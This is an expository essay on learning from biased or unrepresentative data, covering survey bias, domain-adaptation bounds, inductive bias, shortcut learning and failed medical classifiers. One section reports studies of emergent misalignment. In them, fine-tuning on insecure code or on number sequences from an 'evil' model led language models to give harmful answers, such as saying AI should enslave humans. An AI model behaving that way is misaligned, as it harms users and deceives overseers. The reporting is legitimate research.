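In one large election survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Trump and reporting one's choice, which means Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to report theirs. Meng's rough guess is that 1% of eligible US voters, or about 2.3 million people, answered the polls combined before the 2016 presidential election. With a correlation of this size, their answers would be about as informative as those of 400 people chosen at random.

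Such a correlation can come from a difference in response rates that is easy to miss. If half of all voters supported Trump, and 0.95 per cent of his supporters and 1.05 per cent of other voters answered, his share of the sample would be 47.5 per cent instead of 50.

If pollsters reach twice as many people by the same methods, 1.9 per cent of Trump's supporters and 2.1 per cent of the others will answer. Trump's share of the sample stays at 47.5 per cent, and the sample is still worth 400 random cases. In the formula, √((1 − f)/f) falls as f rises, but the correlation rises from 0.005 to about 0.007 and offsets the fall.

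However, the usual margin of error shrinks as the sample grows, so a large biased sample can mislead more than a small one. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 2.3 million answers, the margin is less than 0.1 points, so the interval around 47.5 per cent almost certainly misses the true figure. A poll of 400 people with the same bias has a margin of about 5 points, and its interval contains the true figure about 84 per cent of the time.

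Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping the correlation to around 1/√N in a population of N people, or about 0.00007 for US voters. Few other ways of recruiting people could achieve this. A given correlation ρ also matters more in a larger population, because the error is ρ√(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. If the correlation were 0.05, even data on half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400.

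A sample that covers nearly everyone is safe because too few people are missing to change the average much. Suppose half of a population would answer yes to a question, and everyone missing from the sample is in that half. If 1 per cent of the population is missing, 49.5 per cent of the sample answers yes, but if half is missing, nobody in the sample does. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), warns against applying intuition from a 99 per cent sample to data that are big but far from complete.

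Big data sets can still be the better choice. Meng compares administrative records covering 80 per cent of a population with a survey that contacts 1 per cent of it and has a 60 per cent response rate. The records give the smaller error unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's, or 13 times if they cover only half the population. Using correlations like those from the 2016 election, Meng would trust the 80 per cent records over the survey but would not be confident about the 50 per cent records.

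Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because R equals 1 for everyone in it. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, likewise say that no learning method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of the filter. They prove that when the filter is known and the samples together cover the whole population, a corrected method can learn at about the same rate as from unbiased data. More cases then help, but only because the correction uses information from outside the sample.

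### Three surveys of vaccination

Statisticians can rarely calculate the correlation, but they could for the US vaccination campaign of 2021 because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the CDC's counts with three online surveys of adults. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran the largest with Facebook, the Census Bureau ran the second, and the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos ran the third.

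| Survey | Responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 | Range if the CDC's count was off by up to 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14 to 20 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 11 to 17 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 points |

The Axios-Ipsos survey's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of its 11 waves. The Census survey's intervals missed it in almost every wave, and the Facebook survey's were too narrow to see on the paper's graph. By April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated the national vaccination rate about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would. By Meng's formula, a correlation of only about 0.01 would explain a 17-point error in a survey of that size.

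The Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake partly because people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were underrepresented by nearly 20 points even after weighting. Its weights left out education and race. The Census survey's weights included both, but it still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May, so some of the selection must have depended on other traits. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship as one possibility.

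The small survey did better because Ipsos recruits its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gives tablets and internet access to members who have none at home. A survey of 1,000 Facebook users would presumably have been as biased as the survey of 250,000, although its wider margin of error would have been slightly less misleading.

The designers of the Facebook survey, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), replied to an early version of the study in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination but argue that they built it to detect changes over time and differences between places. A bias that is the same everywhere cancels out in such comparisons. A random sample of ten or twenty people could not rank fifty states, so they calculated how large one would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. It would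 have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst date, and up to more than 70,000 in other weeks.

This reply works well for rankings, and the published version of the study supports it in part. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the match between the survey's ranking of the states and the CDC's rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May. The reply works less well for changes over time. The survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the bias did not cancel out and the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccination. Reinhart and Tibshirani also report that, within most states, the survey's estimates and the CDC's figures rose together. That is weak evidence, because the share of people who have had a first dose hardly ever falls, so almost any survey would have shown it rising.

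### A bound on target error

Meng's formula requires the answer that the maker of a rule is trying to find. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can say about target error beforehand, with labelled cases from the source of the learning set but only unlabelled cases from the target population. As before, P is the distribution behind the learning set, Q is that of the target population, and H is the set of rules that the maker might adopt. For every rule h in H,

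target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ.

The source error is the probability that h is wrong under P. D measures how much P and Q differ, as far as the rules in H can detect. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. The rule that achieves it is the best joint rule, h*.

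The proof takes three steps:

1. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the probability under Q that h and h* disagree.
2. By the definition of D, that probability is at most D more than the probability under P that they disagree.
3. Whenever h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The probability under P that they disagree is therefore at most the sum of their source errors.

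Adding these up gives the source error of h, D and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

The analyst can estimate the source error from labelled cases, and can estimate D without labels from the target population. To estimate D, the analyst pools equal numbers of unlabelled cases from the source and the target, then trains a classifier to tell which of the two each case came from, using the regions where pairs of rules in H disagree. If the best such classifier is wrong for a share e of the pool, D is about 1 − 2e. D is therefore about zero if that classifier can only guess, and about 0.2 if it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. But λ depends on the target error of h*, which the analyst cannot estimate without labelled cases from the target population.

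In the clinic example, nothing distinguishes patients without A from other people without A, so D is zero. The rule "no A, therefore B" also has a source error of zero. It is the best joint rule as well, and its target error is one half, so λ is one half. The bound is therefore 0 + 0 + 1/2, which equals the rule's actual target error, but all of it comes from λ, which the clinic cannot estimate.

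Ben-David and colleagues focus mainly on problems where λ is small, as it would be for a spam filter if users largely agree on what counts as spam. A common strategy in machine learning is to reduce D by transforming the features until the source and target cases look alike, and to look for a rule with a low source error on the transformed features. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple example in which this strategy increases λ. The source cases lie between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −1/2. The target cases lie between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 3/2. The rule "class 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies both sets perfectly, so λ starts at zero.

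Adding 1 to every source case and subtracting 1 from every target case spreads both groups evenly between 0 and 1, so D is zero. But class 1 is now the upper half of the source cases and the lower half of the target cases. Any rule is therefore right about one and wrong about the other when a source case and a target case fall at the same point, so its source error and target error add up to 1. A rule that makes no errors on the source cases is wrong about every target case.

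Even when λ is small, the bound can be too loose to use. D is a worst case over all pairs of rules, including rules that the maker would never choose. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a later measure that is tighter because it fixes one rule of the pair as the one learned. Estimating D from unlabelled cases also requires an allowance for sampling error. For rules with a VC dimension of 10 and 5,000 unlabelled cases from each source, the allowance in the 2010 theorem is about 0.78 at 95 per cent confidence, which makes the bound nearly useless before any other term is added. Reducing the allowance to 0.05 requires about two million cases from each source. Collecting more cases reduces this allowance but does not change D or λ.

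The difficulties are worse for neural networks. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 bounds of this general type and found no calculated value for the complete bound in any of the original papers. A modern network has a very large VC dimension, and finding the worst pair of rules usually takes too much computation to be practical. An approximate search may miss the worst pair and so underestimate D, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

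Breitholtz and Johansson then tested four of the more promising bounds, two of which they had adapted, on images of digits and on X-rays. They chose favourable conditions, in which only the mix of features changed and every combination of features in the target population could also occur in the learning set. All four bounds on the error rate were above 1, and so uninformative. Some became informative with a method that uses part of the learning set to choose a starting network and penalises the final network for moving away from it. But these guarantees would not cover the clinic, where the link between features and class is different: all patients without A have B, compared with half of the people without A in the population. Nobody can confirm from unlabelled target cases that this link is unchanged.

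### Do fine differences between rules matter?

If the learning set is distorted, a small advantage of one rule over another may also be unreliable. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand (2006) made this argument against much of the research on new classification methods. He began by observing that simple methods achieve most of the possible improvement. For ten randomly selected data sets, he compared the best published result with that of linear discriminant analysis, a 1936 method that separates classes with flat boundaries. The old method achieved at least 85 per cent of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class, and more than 90 per cent in most of the data sets.

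The remaining improvement comes from finer details of the data, which Hand expects to be less likely to recur in a different population. Suppose two rules disagree on 5 per cent of the cases in a sample, with the complex rule right on 3 per cent and the simple rule right on the other 2 per cent. The complex rule is then more accurate by one percentage point. If the cases that only the complex rule gets right are half as common in the target population, the simple rule is more accurate by half a point.

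Hand tested the idea on personal loans from a large UK bank. He built a linear rule and a more complex decision tree from every other customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to alternate customers up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its advantage began to fade around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have known how all of the first 5,000 turned out until about the time it reached that customer, and the tree would have lost much of its advantage just as it came into use. The test covers one bank and one pair of rules, and it concerns change over time rather than selection, but Hand expects selection to have the same effect.

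The statistician Willi Sauerbrei, whom Hand credits in the paper, objected that when both error rates are low, the simple method can achieve most of the improvement and still make several times as many errors. In one of the ten data sets, the linear method was wrong for 8.3 per cent of cases, almost six times as many as the best method's 1.4 per cent. Hand replied that such a gap affects only a small proportion of new cases and could vanish once the population changes. His reply is convincing for a gap of half a percentage point, but reversing a gap of seven points would take a much larger distortion. Neural networks' later gains in image recognition were also far too large to dismiss in this way.

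Hand recommends simple rules when little is known about how the learning set and the target population differ, because he expects coarse patterns to persist better than fine ones. He does not say that simple rules will always do better, since that depends on what the difference is. His reasoning is plausible for a bank whose customers change gradually. His advice would not have helped the clinic, because its rule already uses only a single yes/no feature and its perfect record is due entirely to the filter.

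## Which rule does a learner pick when several fit equally well?

Hand's advice to prefer simple rules matters because, for any finite learning set, many rules fit equally well but classify other cases differently. The data give no basis for choosing between them, so the choice depends on something about the learner, whether the learner is a person, a statistical method or a neural network.

### Six bowls of oatmeal

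Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the problem with someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. If each feature has two values, there are eight kinds of bowl and 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Suppose the person has tried six kinds and disliked them all, but has never had a bowl that was both hot and bright. Four rules then fit everything the person knows:

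- Rule A: no bowl is tasty.
- Rule B: a bowl is tasty if it is hot and bright.
- Rule C: a bowl is tasty if it is hot and bright and does not smell.
- Rule D: a bowl is tasty if it is hot and bright and smells.

| Temperature | Colour | Smell | Experience | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Dull | No | Not tasty | No | No | No | No |
| Cold | Dull | Yes | Not tasty | No | No | No | No |
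| Cold | Bright | No | Not tasty | No | No | No | No |
| Cold | Bright | Yes | Not tasty | No | No | No | No |
| Hot | Dull | No | Not tasty | No | No | No | No |
| Hot | Dull | Yes | Not tasty | No | No | No | No |
| Hot | Bright | No | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hot | Bright | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Most people would choose Rule A, but all four rules fit the six bowls with an in-sample error of zero. Two more breakfasts could be enough to identify the right rule if the kitchen ever serves hot, bright oatmeal. If it never does, even a thousand more breakfasts would not rule out any of the four.

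### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known statement of the problem in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the two rules imply different colours for every emerald first examined after t.

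Here the learning set is drawn from a distribution P that contains only emeralds examined before t, while the target population includes later ones. The two rules agree on every emerald in P, so no number of emeralds examined before t can distinguish between them.

An obvious objection is that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied by defining a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which they would define as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise".

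Goodman proposed that we should trust words with a long record of use in successful predictions, such as "green", over words without one, such as "grue". This describes people's practice well, but it assumes that past habits of prediction will continue to work. It also gives little guidance about features that nobody has used before, such as those a neural network constructs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

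In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that if every possible labelling of the cases is equally likely to be the true one, every learner has an expected error of 1/2 on cases outside its learning set. This seems to leave no basis for choosing between rules. Among the labellings that agree with the learning set, exactly half put any given missing case in one class and half in the other, so whichever class the learner predicts has an even chance of being wrong.

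The proof does not depend on how the learner chose its rule, so it applies to absurd methods as well as sensible ones. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same set of favourite algorithms. One picks the algorithm that does best in cross-validation, and the other picks the one that does worst. The theorem implies that, without assumptions about the world, there is no reason to prefer the first scientist's conclusions to the second's.

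The averaging is the weak point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that treating all labellings as equally likely means assuming that the class of each new case is a fair coin toss, however many cases the learner has already seen. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so all learners do equally badly in it. Wolpert defended the assumption by arguing that a different weighting could favour any algorithm as easily as its opposite, and that the algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all possible weightings. But this second average treats all weightings alike, which needs as much justification as treating all labellings alike. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that Wolpert has not provided that justification, and I can see no way around their point that he was the one who had to.

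The theorem is compatible with the counting bound. A rule fixed in advance would hardly ever match 20 coin tosses, so such a fit is evidence against the coin-toss world for anyone not already certain of living in it.

A weaker result holds without the averaging. Every procedure that turns data into a rule does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. In the oatmeal example, if Rule B is true, a learner that always chooses Rule A fails and one that always chooses Rule B succeeds. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer one rule to another when both fit the data equally well. Wolpert's formula expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers, one for the learner and one for the world, each with an entry for every possible target. The more closely the two lists are aligned, the better the learner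 does.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods can still be justified, because they take two inputs: the data and a set of candidate rules, H, which the user supplies. The user's assumptions go into H. One such method picks the rule in H that makes the fewest errors on the learning set. If H is finite and the n cases are independent draws from P, the expected error of the chosen rule under P exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most

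√(ln |H| / 2n).

With a million rules and 10,000 cases, the limit is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most errors, comes equally close to the worst rule in H. Someone who believes H contains a good rule therefore has a reason to prefer the first method to the second, whatever P is.

This is a good answer to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it doesn't justify the choice of H, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. They compare this problem with David Hume's argument that all induction rests on one principle, the uniformity of nature, which nobody can defend without circularity. Some later philosophers have replied that each inference instead rests on its own local assumption. A researcher can question and defend a local assumption, though defending it will require further assumptions.

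Like the counting bound, the guarantee covers only new cases from P, so it doesn't cover hot, bright oatmeal if the kitchen never serves any. It also applies less well to neural networks than to older methods, because a network's set of candidate rules is hard to separate from its training method.

### Does it help to prefer simple rules?

A common inductive bias is to choose the simplest rule that fits. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out the standard argument for it. Give every rule a description in a binary code in which no description is the beginning of another. Short descriptions are scarce, so the reasoning behind the counting bound applies to the rules that have them. With 95 per cent probability, every rule that fits all n cases has an error under P of at most

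(k ln 2 + 3) / n,

where k is the length of its description in bits. For 1,000 cases, the limit is 1.7 per cent for a rule of 20 bits and 35 per cent for a rule of 500 bits.

The argument works for any code that the analyst fixes before seeing the data, including one in which "grue" has a short description and "green" a long one. It relies on the analyst committing to a short list of favoured rules, so it would hold even if simple rules were no more likely to be true than complicated ones.

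In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) tested how well simple rules do in practice by comparing rules that use a single feature with decision trees from C4, then a leading program. Holte randomly split each of 16 data sets 25 times, each time drawing rules from two-thirds of the cases and testing them on the rest. The one-feature rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the trees. Two data sets caused much of the gap. On one of them, about chess endgames, the one-feature rule was right for 67.6 per cent of cases and the tree for 99.2 per cent. On the other 14 data sets, the average gap was 3.1 points.

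The result showed that much of the data researchers then used to compare programs was easy to classify. It is weaker evidence for simplicity in general, because the trees were more accurate on all 16 data sets. Sauerbrei's objection to Hand applies here too. On a data set about thyroid disease, the one-feature rule misclassified 2.8 per cent of cases, about three times the tree's 0.9 per cent. Holte's test cases also came from the same sources as the learning cases, so the comparison does not test Hand's claim that simple rules cope better with a change of population.

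Holte also noticed that a rule using only one feature can generalize as badly as any other. If a medical data set includes patients' names, a rule that looks up the name classifies the whole learning set correctly but is useless for new patients. The rule is simple if we count features, but it is long to write out because it needs an entry for every patient.

### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

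Even a rule with a short description can be the wrong one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a learner that must accept strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Suppose the learning set contains every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so the rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits perfectly. It may well be shorter than a rule that counts digits, but it wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string that qualifies.

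The experimenters tested the idea on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The networks learned to solve nested arithmetic problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. One network could read the whole written record of the calculation so far, while another with the same design could read only the part of the problem it was working on. The experimenters planted a shortcut in the learning set, for example by making a number from deep inside the calculation always equal the final answer.

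With this shortcut in place, both networks got every new problem right. When the experimenters broke the link between the planted number and the answer, the network with the full record was right 7.0 per cent of the time and gave the planted number 92.7 per cent of the time. The network with the restricted view was still right 87.3 per cent of the time. Across six kinds of planted shortcut, the accuracy of the full-record networks fell from at least 99.7 per cent to between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent.

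Yang and colleagues prove that a network with the full record can imitate one with the restricted view without being much larger. Networks with the full record could therefore have learned the correct rule, but training led them to another. Their explanation is that copying a number is simpler than calculating the answer. This is plausible, but the experiment measured which rule the networks followed, not the length of the rule's description. The restricted view worked because its designers knew which parts of the record were irrelevant, which someone making a rule often doesn't know.

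### Underspecification

In other cases, chance decides which rule a learner adopts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many rules that do equally well on held-out cases, which developers take from the same source as the learning set and reserve for testing.

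D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infectious person infects others at the start, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, and the early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.35 with D = 10 and β = 0.75 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.25, so they fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 36 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair and about 6 per cent with the second. When they fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the computer began its search.

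With underspecification, a rule that would work in both populations scores as well under P as any other, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. In a plain mismatch between populations, by contrast, the rule that scores best under P relies on something that fails in the target population, so a developer has to choose between the best score and a reliable rule.

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the network's starting weights. They then compared the resulting models on stress tests, which use cases that differ from the learning set in a chosen way. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from one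 network that had already learned from 300 million images.

| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

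The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

However, underspecification accounts for only a small part of the failure here, because most of the loss was common to all the copies of ResNet-50. Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, and a copy two standard deviations above the average would have scored less than five points higher.

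The differences were more serious in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early Google language model, using different random seeds. They then trained 20 separate versions of each copy further on a specific task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models did about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings.

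The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". For each occupation, the experimenters measured how much closer the model placed the occupation sentence to the woman sentence than to the man sentence, then correlated this gap with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. A model that did not use gender stereotypes would show no correlation. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the more accurate models were only slightly more stereotyped. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have released a model from either end of the range.

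Varying the seed can reveal underspecification but cannot rule it out. If every copy of a network is biased toward the same shortcut, all of them will fail in the same way, and the failure will look like a plain mismatch. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the networks that copied the planted number could have learned a correct rule that fitted equally well.

### Traces of cameras and file formats

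A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the learning set but not in the target population. People can often spot one once they know to look for it, as with the age of the blood donors in the start-up's learning set. Research from 2026 shows that image models also use features that people cannot see.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, re-examined a task in which a model identifies which of several collections a photograph came from. In an earlier study by Liu and He, a network got 84.7 per cent right with three large collections from the web, where guessing would give about 33 per cent. Twenty human experts scored only 45.4 per cent, while a tiny network with 7,000 adjustable numbers scored 72.4 per cent. These results cast doubt on researchers' earlier view that high scores are evidence that the collections differ in content.

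Saleknia and Sabokrou trace the networks' success largely to image resolution. The collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing a picture to a standard size leaves faint traces of its original size. Networks could still identify the collection when the experimenters used computer-generated images with no meaningful content. When a program grouped the photographs by content without being told their source, its groups matched the collections barely better than chance.

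The experiment with meaningless images shows that resolution is enough for a high score. The grouping result is weaker evidence that the contents are alike. A program that sorts pictures into a few broad groups tends to divide them by their largest differences, such as animals versus buildings, and could miss a smaller difference present throughout a collection.

Resolution works for identifying a collection, but it becomes a problem when it is linked to the class that a model is supposed to recognise by content. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found links of this kind in standard learning sets. In a large set of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

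To test whether such links matter, they created stronger ones. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They then recompressed every image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, and trained a new network for each value of p. As p rose, the networks' internal representations contained more information about compression, and differences in compression interfered more with their recognition of objects. At high values of p, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same links between class and compression as the learning set.

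This experiment shows that a network will use an invisible trace alongside content, and will rely on it more as the trace becomes more informative. Relying on the trace would raise its score on a held-out test from the same collection, because the held-out images carry the same traces. However, the links that occur naturally are much weaker than most of those in the experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and compression was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. The results therefore do not show that ordinary models ignore content.

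### Language models that learn a broader rule than the data require

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The examples usually cover a narrow task, so they don't determine how the model should behave outside that task.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. Both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "act like a malicious assistant", would have fitted these examples.

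The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming requests. It also gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of a set of selected questions unrelated to programming. For example, it advised breaking the law or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful answers to these questions, while a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

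Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out which part of the data caused the effect. Models that learned from secure code did not show it. Models that learned from the same insecure code did not show it either when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, so the flaws alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention that the examples imply.

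The rule the models adopted was not completely general either. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the unrelated questions, and harmful answers became more common when the experimenters asked for replies formatted as code. In a second experiment, the learning set contained only number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. The effect was strongest when the experimenters worded their questions like the examples in that set.

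Other groups have found the same pattern with other models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Filtering the examples may not prevent the effect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that generated number sequences as training data for another model. The experimenters removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make the second model misaligned.

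Models may not settle on the narrow rule because the broad one is easier to reach in training and more stable. Soligo and colleagues reported both findings in earlier work, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower rule by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time, using one model and a data set of risky financial advice. No run fit the financial examples equally well while behaving clearly better on other topics. This suggests that the preference for the broad rule is robust, but they varied only one aspect of training, so a different method might still find the narrow rule.

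They also fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using the most popular answers in one data set and the least popular in another. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the popular ones caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model losing some of its earlier safety training, which can happen with any new data, rather than from learning anything about malice.

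Fine-tuning can also produce a rule that is too narrow. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models the same information either by fine-tuning them on it or by including it in the text of the request. Overall, the models drew conclusions from it more flexibly when it was in the request. Since the data were the same, the difference came from the inductive biases of the two ways of learning. Lampinen and Chaudhry made fine-tuning generalise better by adding to its learning set the conclusions that a model had drawn when the information was in the request.

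## How badly do such rules fail in real use?

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the shortcut themselves, but in medicine similar flaws have got into learning sets by accident. Researchers often discover them through external validation, testing a finished rule on cases from a different place, time or source than the learning set. They have studied closely why rules for detecting ovarian cancer, pneumonia, COVID-19 and sepsis failed.

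### A blood test for ovarian cancer

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, when about 35 per cent of patients survive for five years. More than 90 per cent survive that long if doctors find it at stage I, the earliest. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) therefore looked for signs of early cancer in blood proteins. They used a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by their ratio of mass to electric charge and gave 15,200 readings per blood sample. Their learning set was 100 samples, half from women with cancer and half from women without. A search program started with hundreds of random sets of 5 to 20 readings, recombined the sets that best separated the two groups, and continued until it found five readings that separated them perfectly.

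With so many readings to choose from, a perfect score on 100 samples was weak evidence for the rule. But Petricoin and colleagues also applied it to 116 new samples, whose diagnoses they hid from the people running the machine. The rule identified all 50 cancers, 18 of them at stage I, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 women without cancer. Chance could not plausibly produce this result, so overfitting was not the main problem. According to *Lessons from controversy* (2005), a commercial screening test was planned for introduction by early 2004, but doubts about whether the results were reproducible delayed it.

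The doubts came from data the same team had put online. *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, 2004) compared the original experiment with two later ones. The second experiment used the same blood samples on a different type of chip, the coated slide that binds the proteins. The third used that type of chip on new samples from 91 healthy women and 162 with cancer. The five readings the team had reported for the second experiment did not separate the healthy women from those with cancer in the third.

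Yet the third data set was suspiciously easy to classify. Baggerly and colleagues classified all 253 samples correctly using two readings. One was at a mass of 2.79, far too light for a protein, where the machine should record only noise. They concluded that the laboratory must have processed the two groups differently. They also found that 16 samples from women with benign disease in the first experiment resembled samples from the second, which suggests that the laboratory changed its procedure partway through. The original study had counted it as a success that its rule classified these 16 samples as not cancer.

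The original team replied that it had mixed the cancer and control samples at random. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, pointed out that the team's website by then described the third experiment's samples as not randomised. In a later experiment with a more precise instrument, the laboratory had run all the control samples before all the cancer samples, and a breakdown had mainly affected the samples it ran last. When the order of processing matches the diagnosis, a rule can use drift in the machine to tell the two groups apart.

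Another group chose 18 readings from the second experiment and reported that they perfectly separated women with cancer from women without it in the third, which looked like a successful external validation. Baggerly and colleagues showed that 18 readings picked at random did almost as well, because the third data set was so easy to separate. Moreover, 13 of the 18 readings were higher in women with cancer in one experiment and lower in the other, which should not happen with a real marker of cancer.

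None of this proves that blood proteins carry no sign of ovarian cancer. Baggerly and colleagues blamed the design of the experiments, not the technology. But the technology added to the problem. Five laboratories later ran the same kind of analysis every week for six weeks, and the alignment of their readings varied more between laboratories than between weeks, according to *Reproducibility of SELDI spectra across time and laboratories*.

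### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for external validation.

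The measure of performance was the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a rule scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Source of the learning set | AUC on new cases from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
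| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The AUC was lower elsewhere in all five comparisons, but only three of the drops were statistically significant. Indiana had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.

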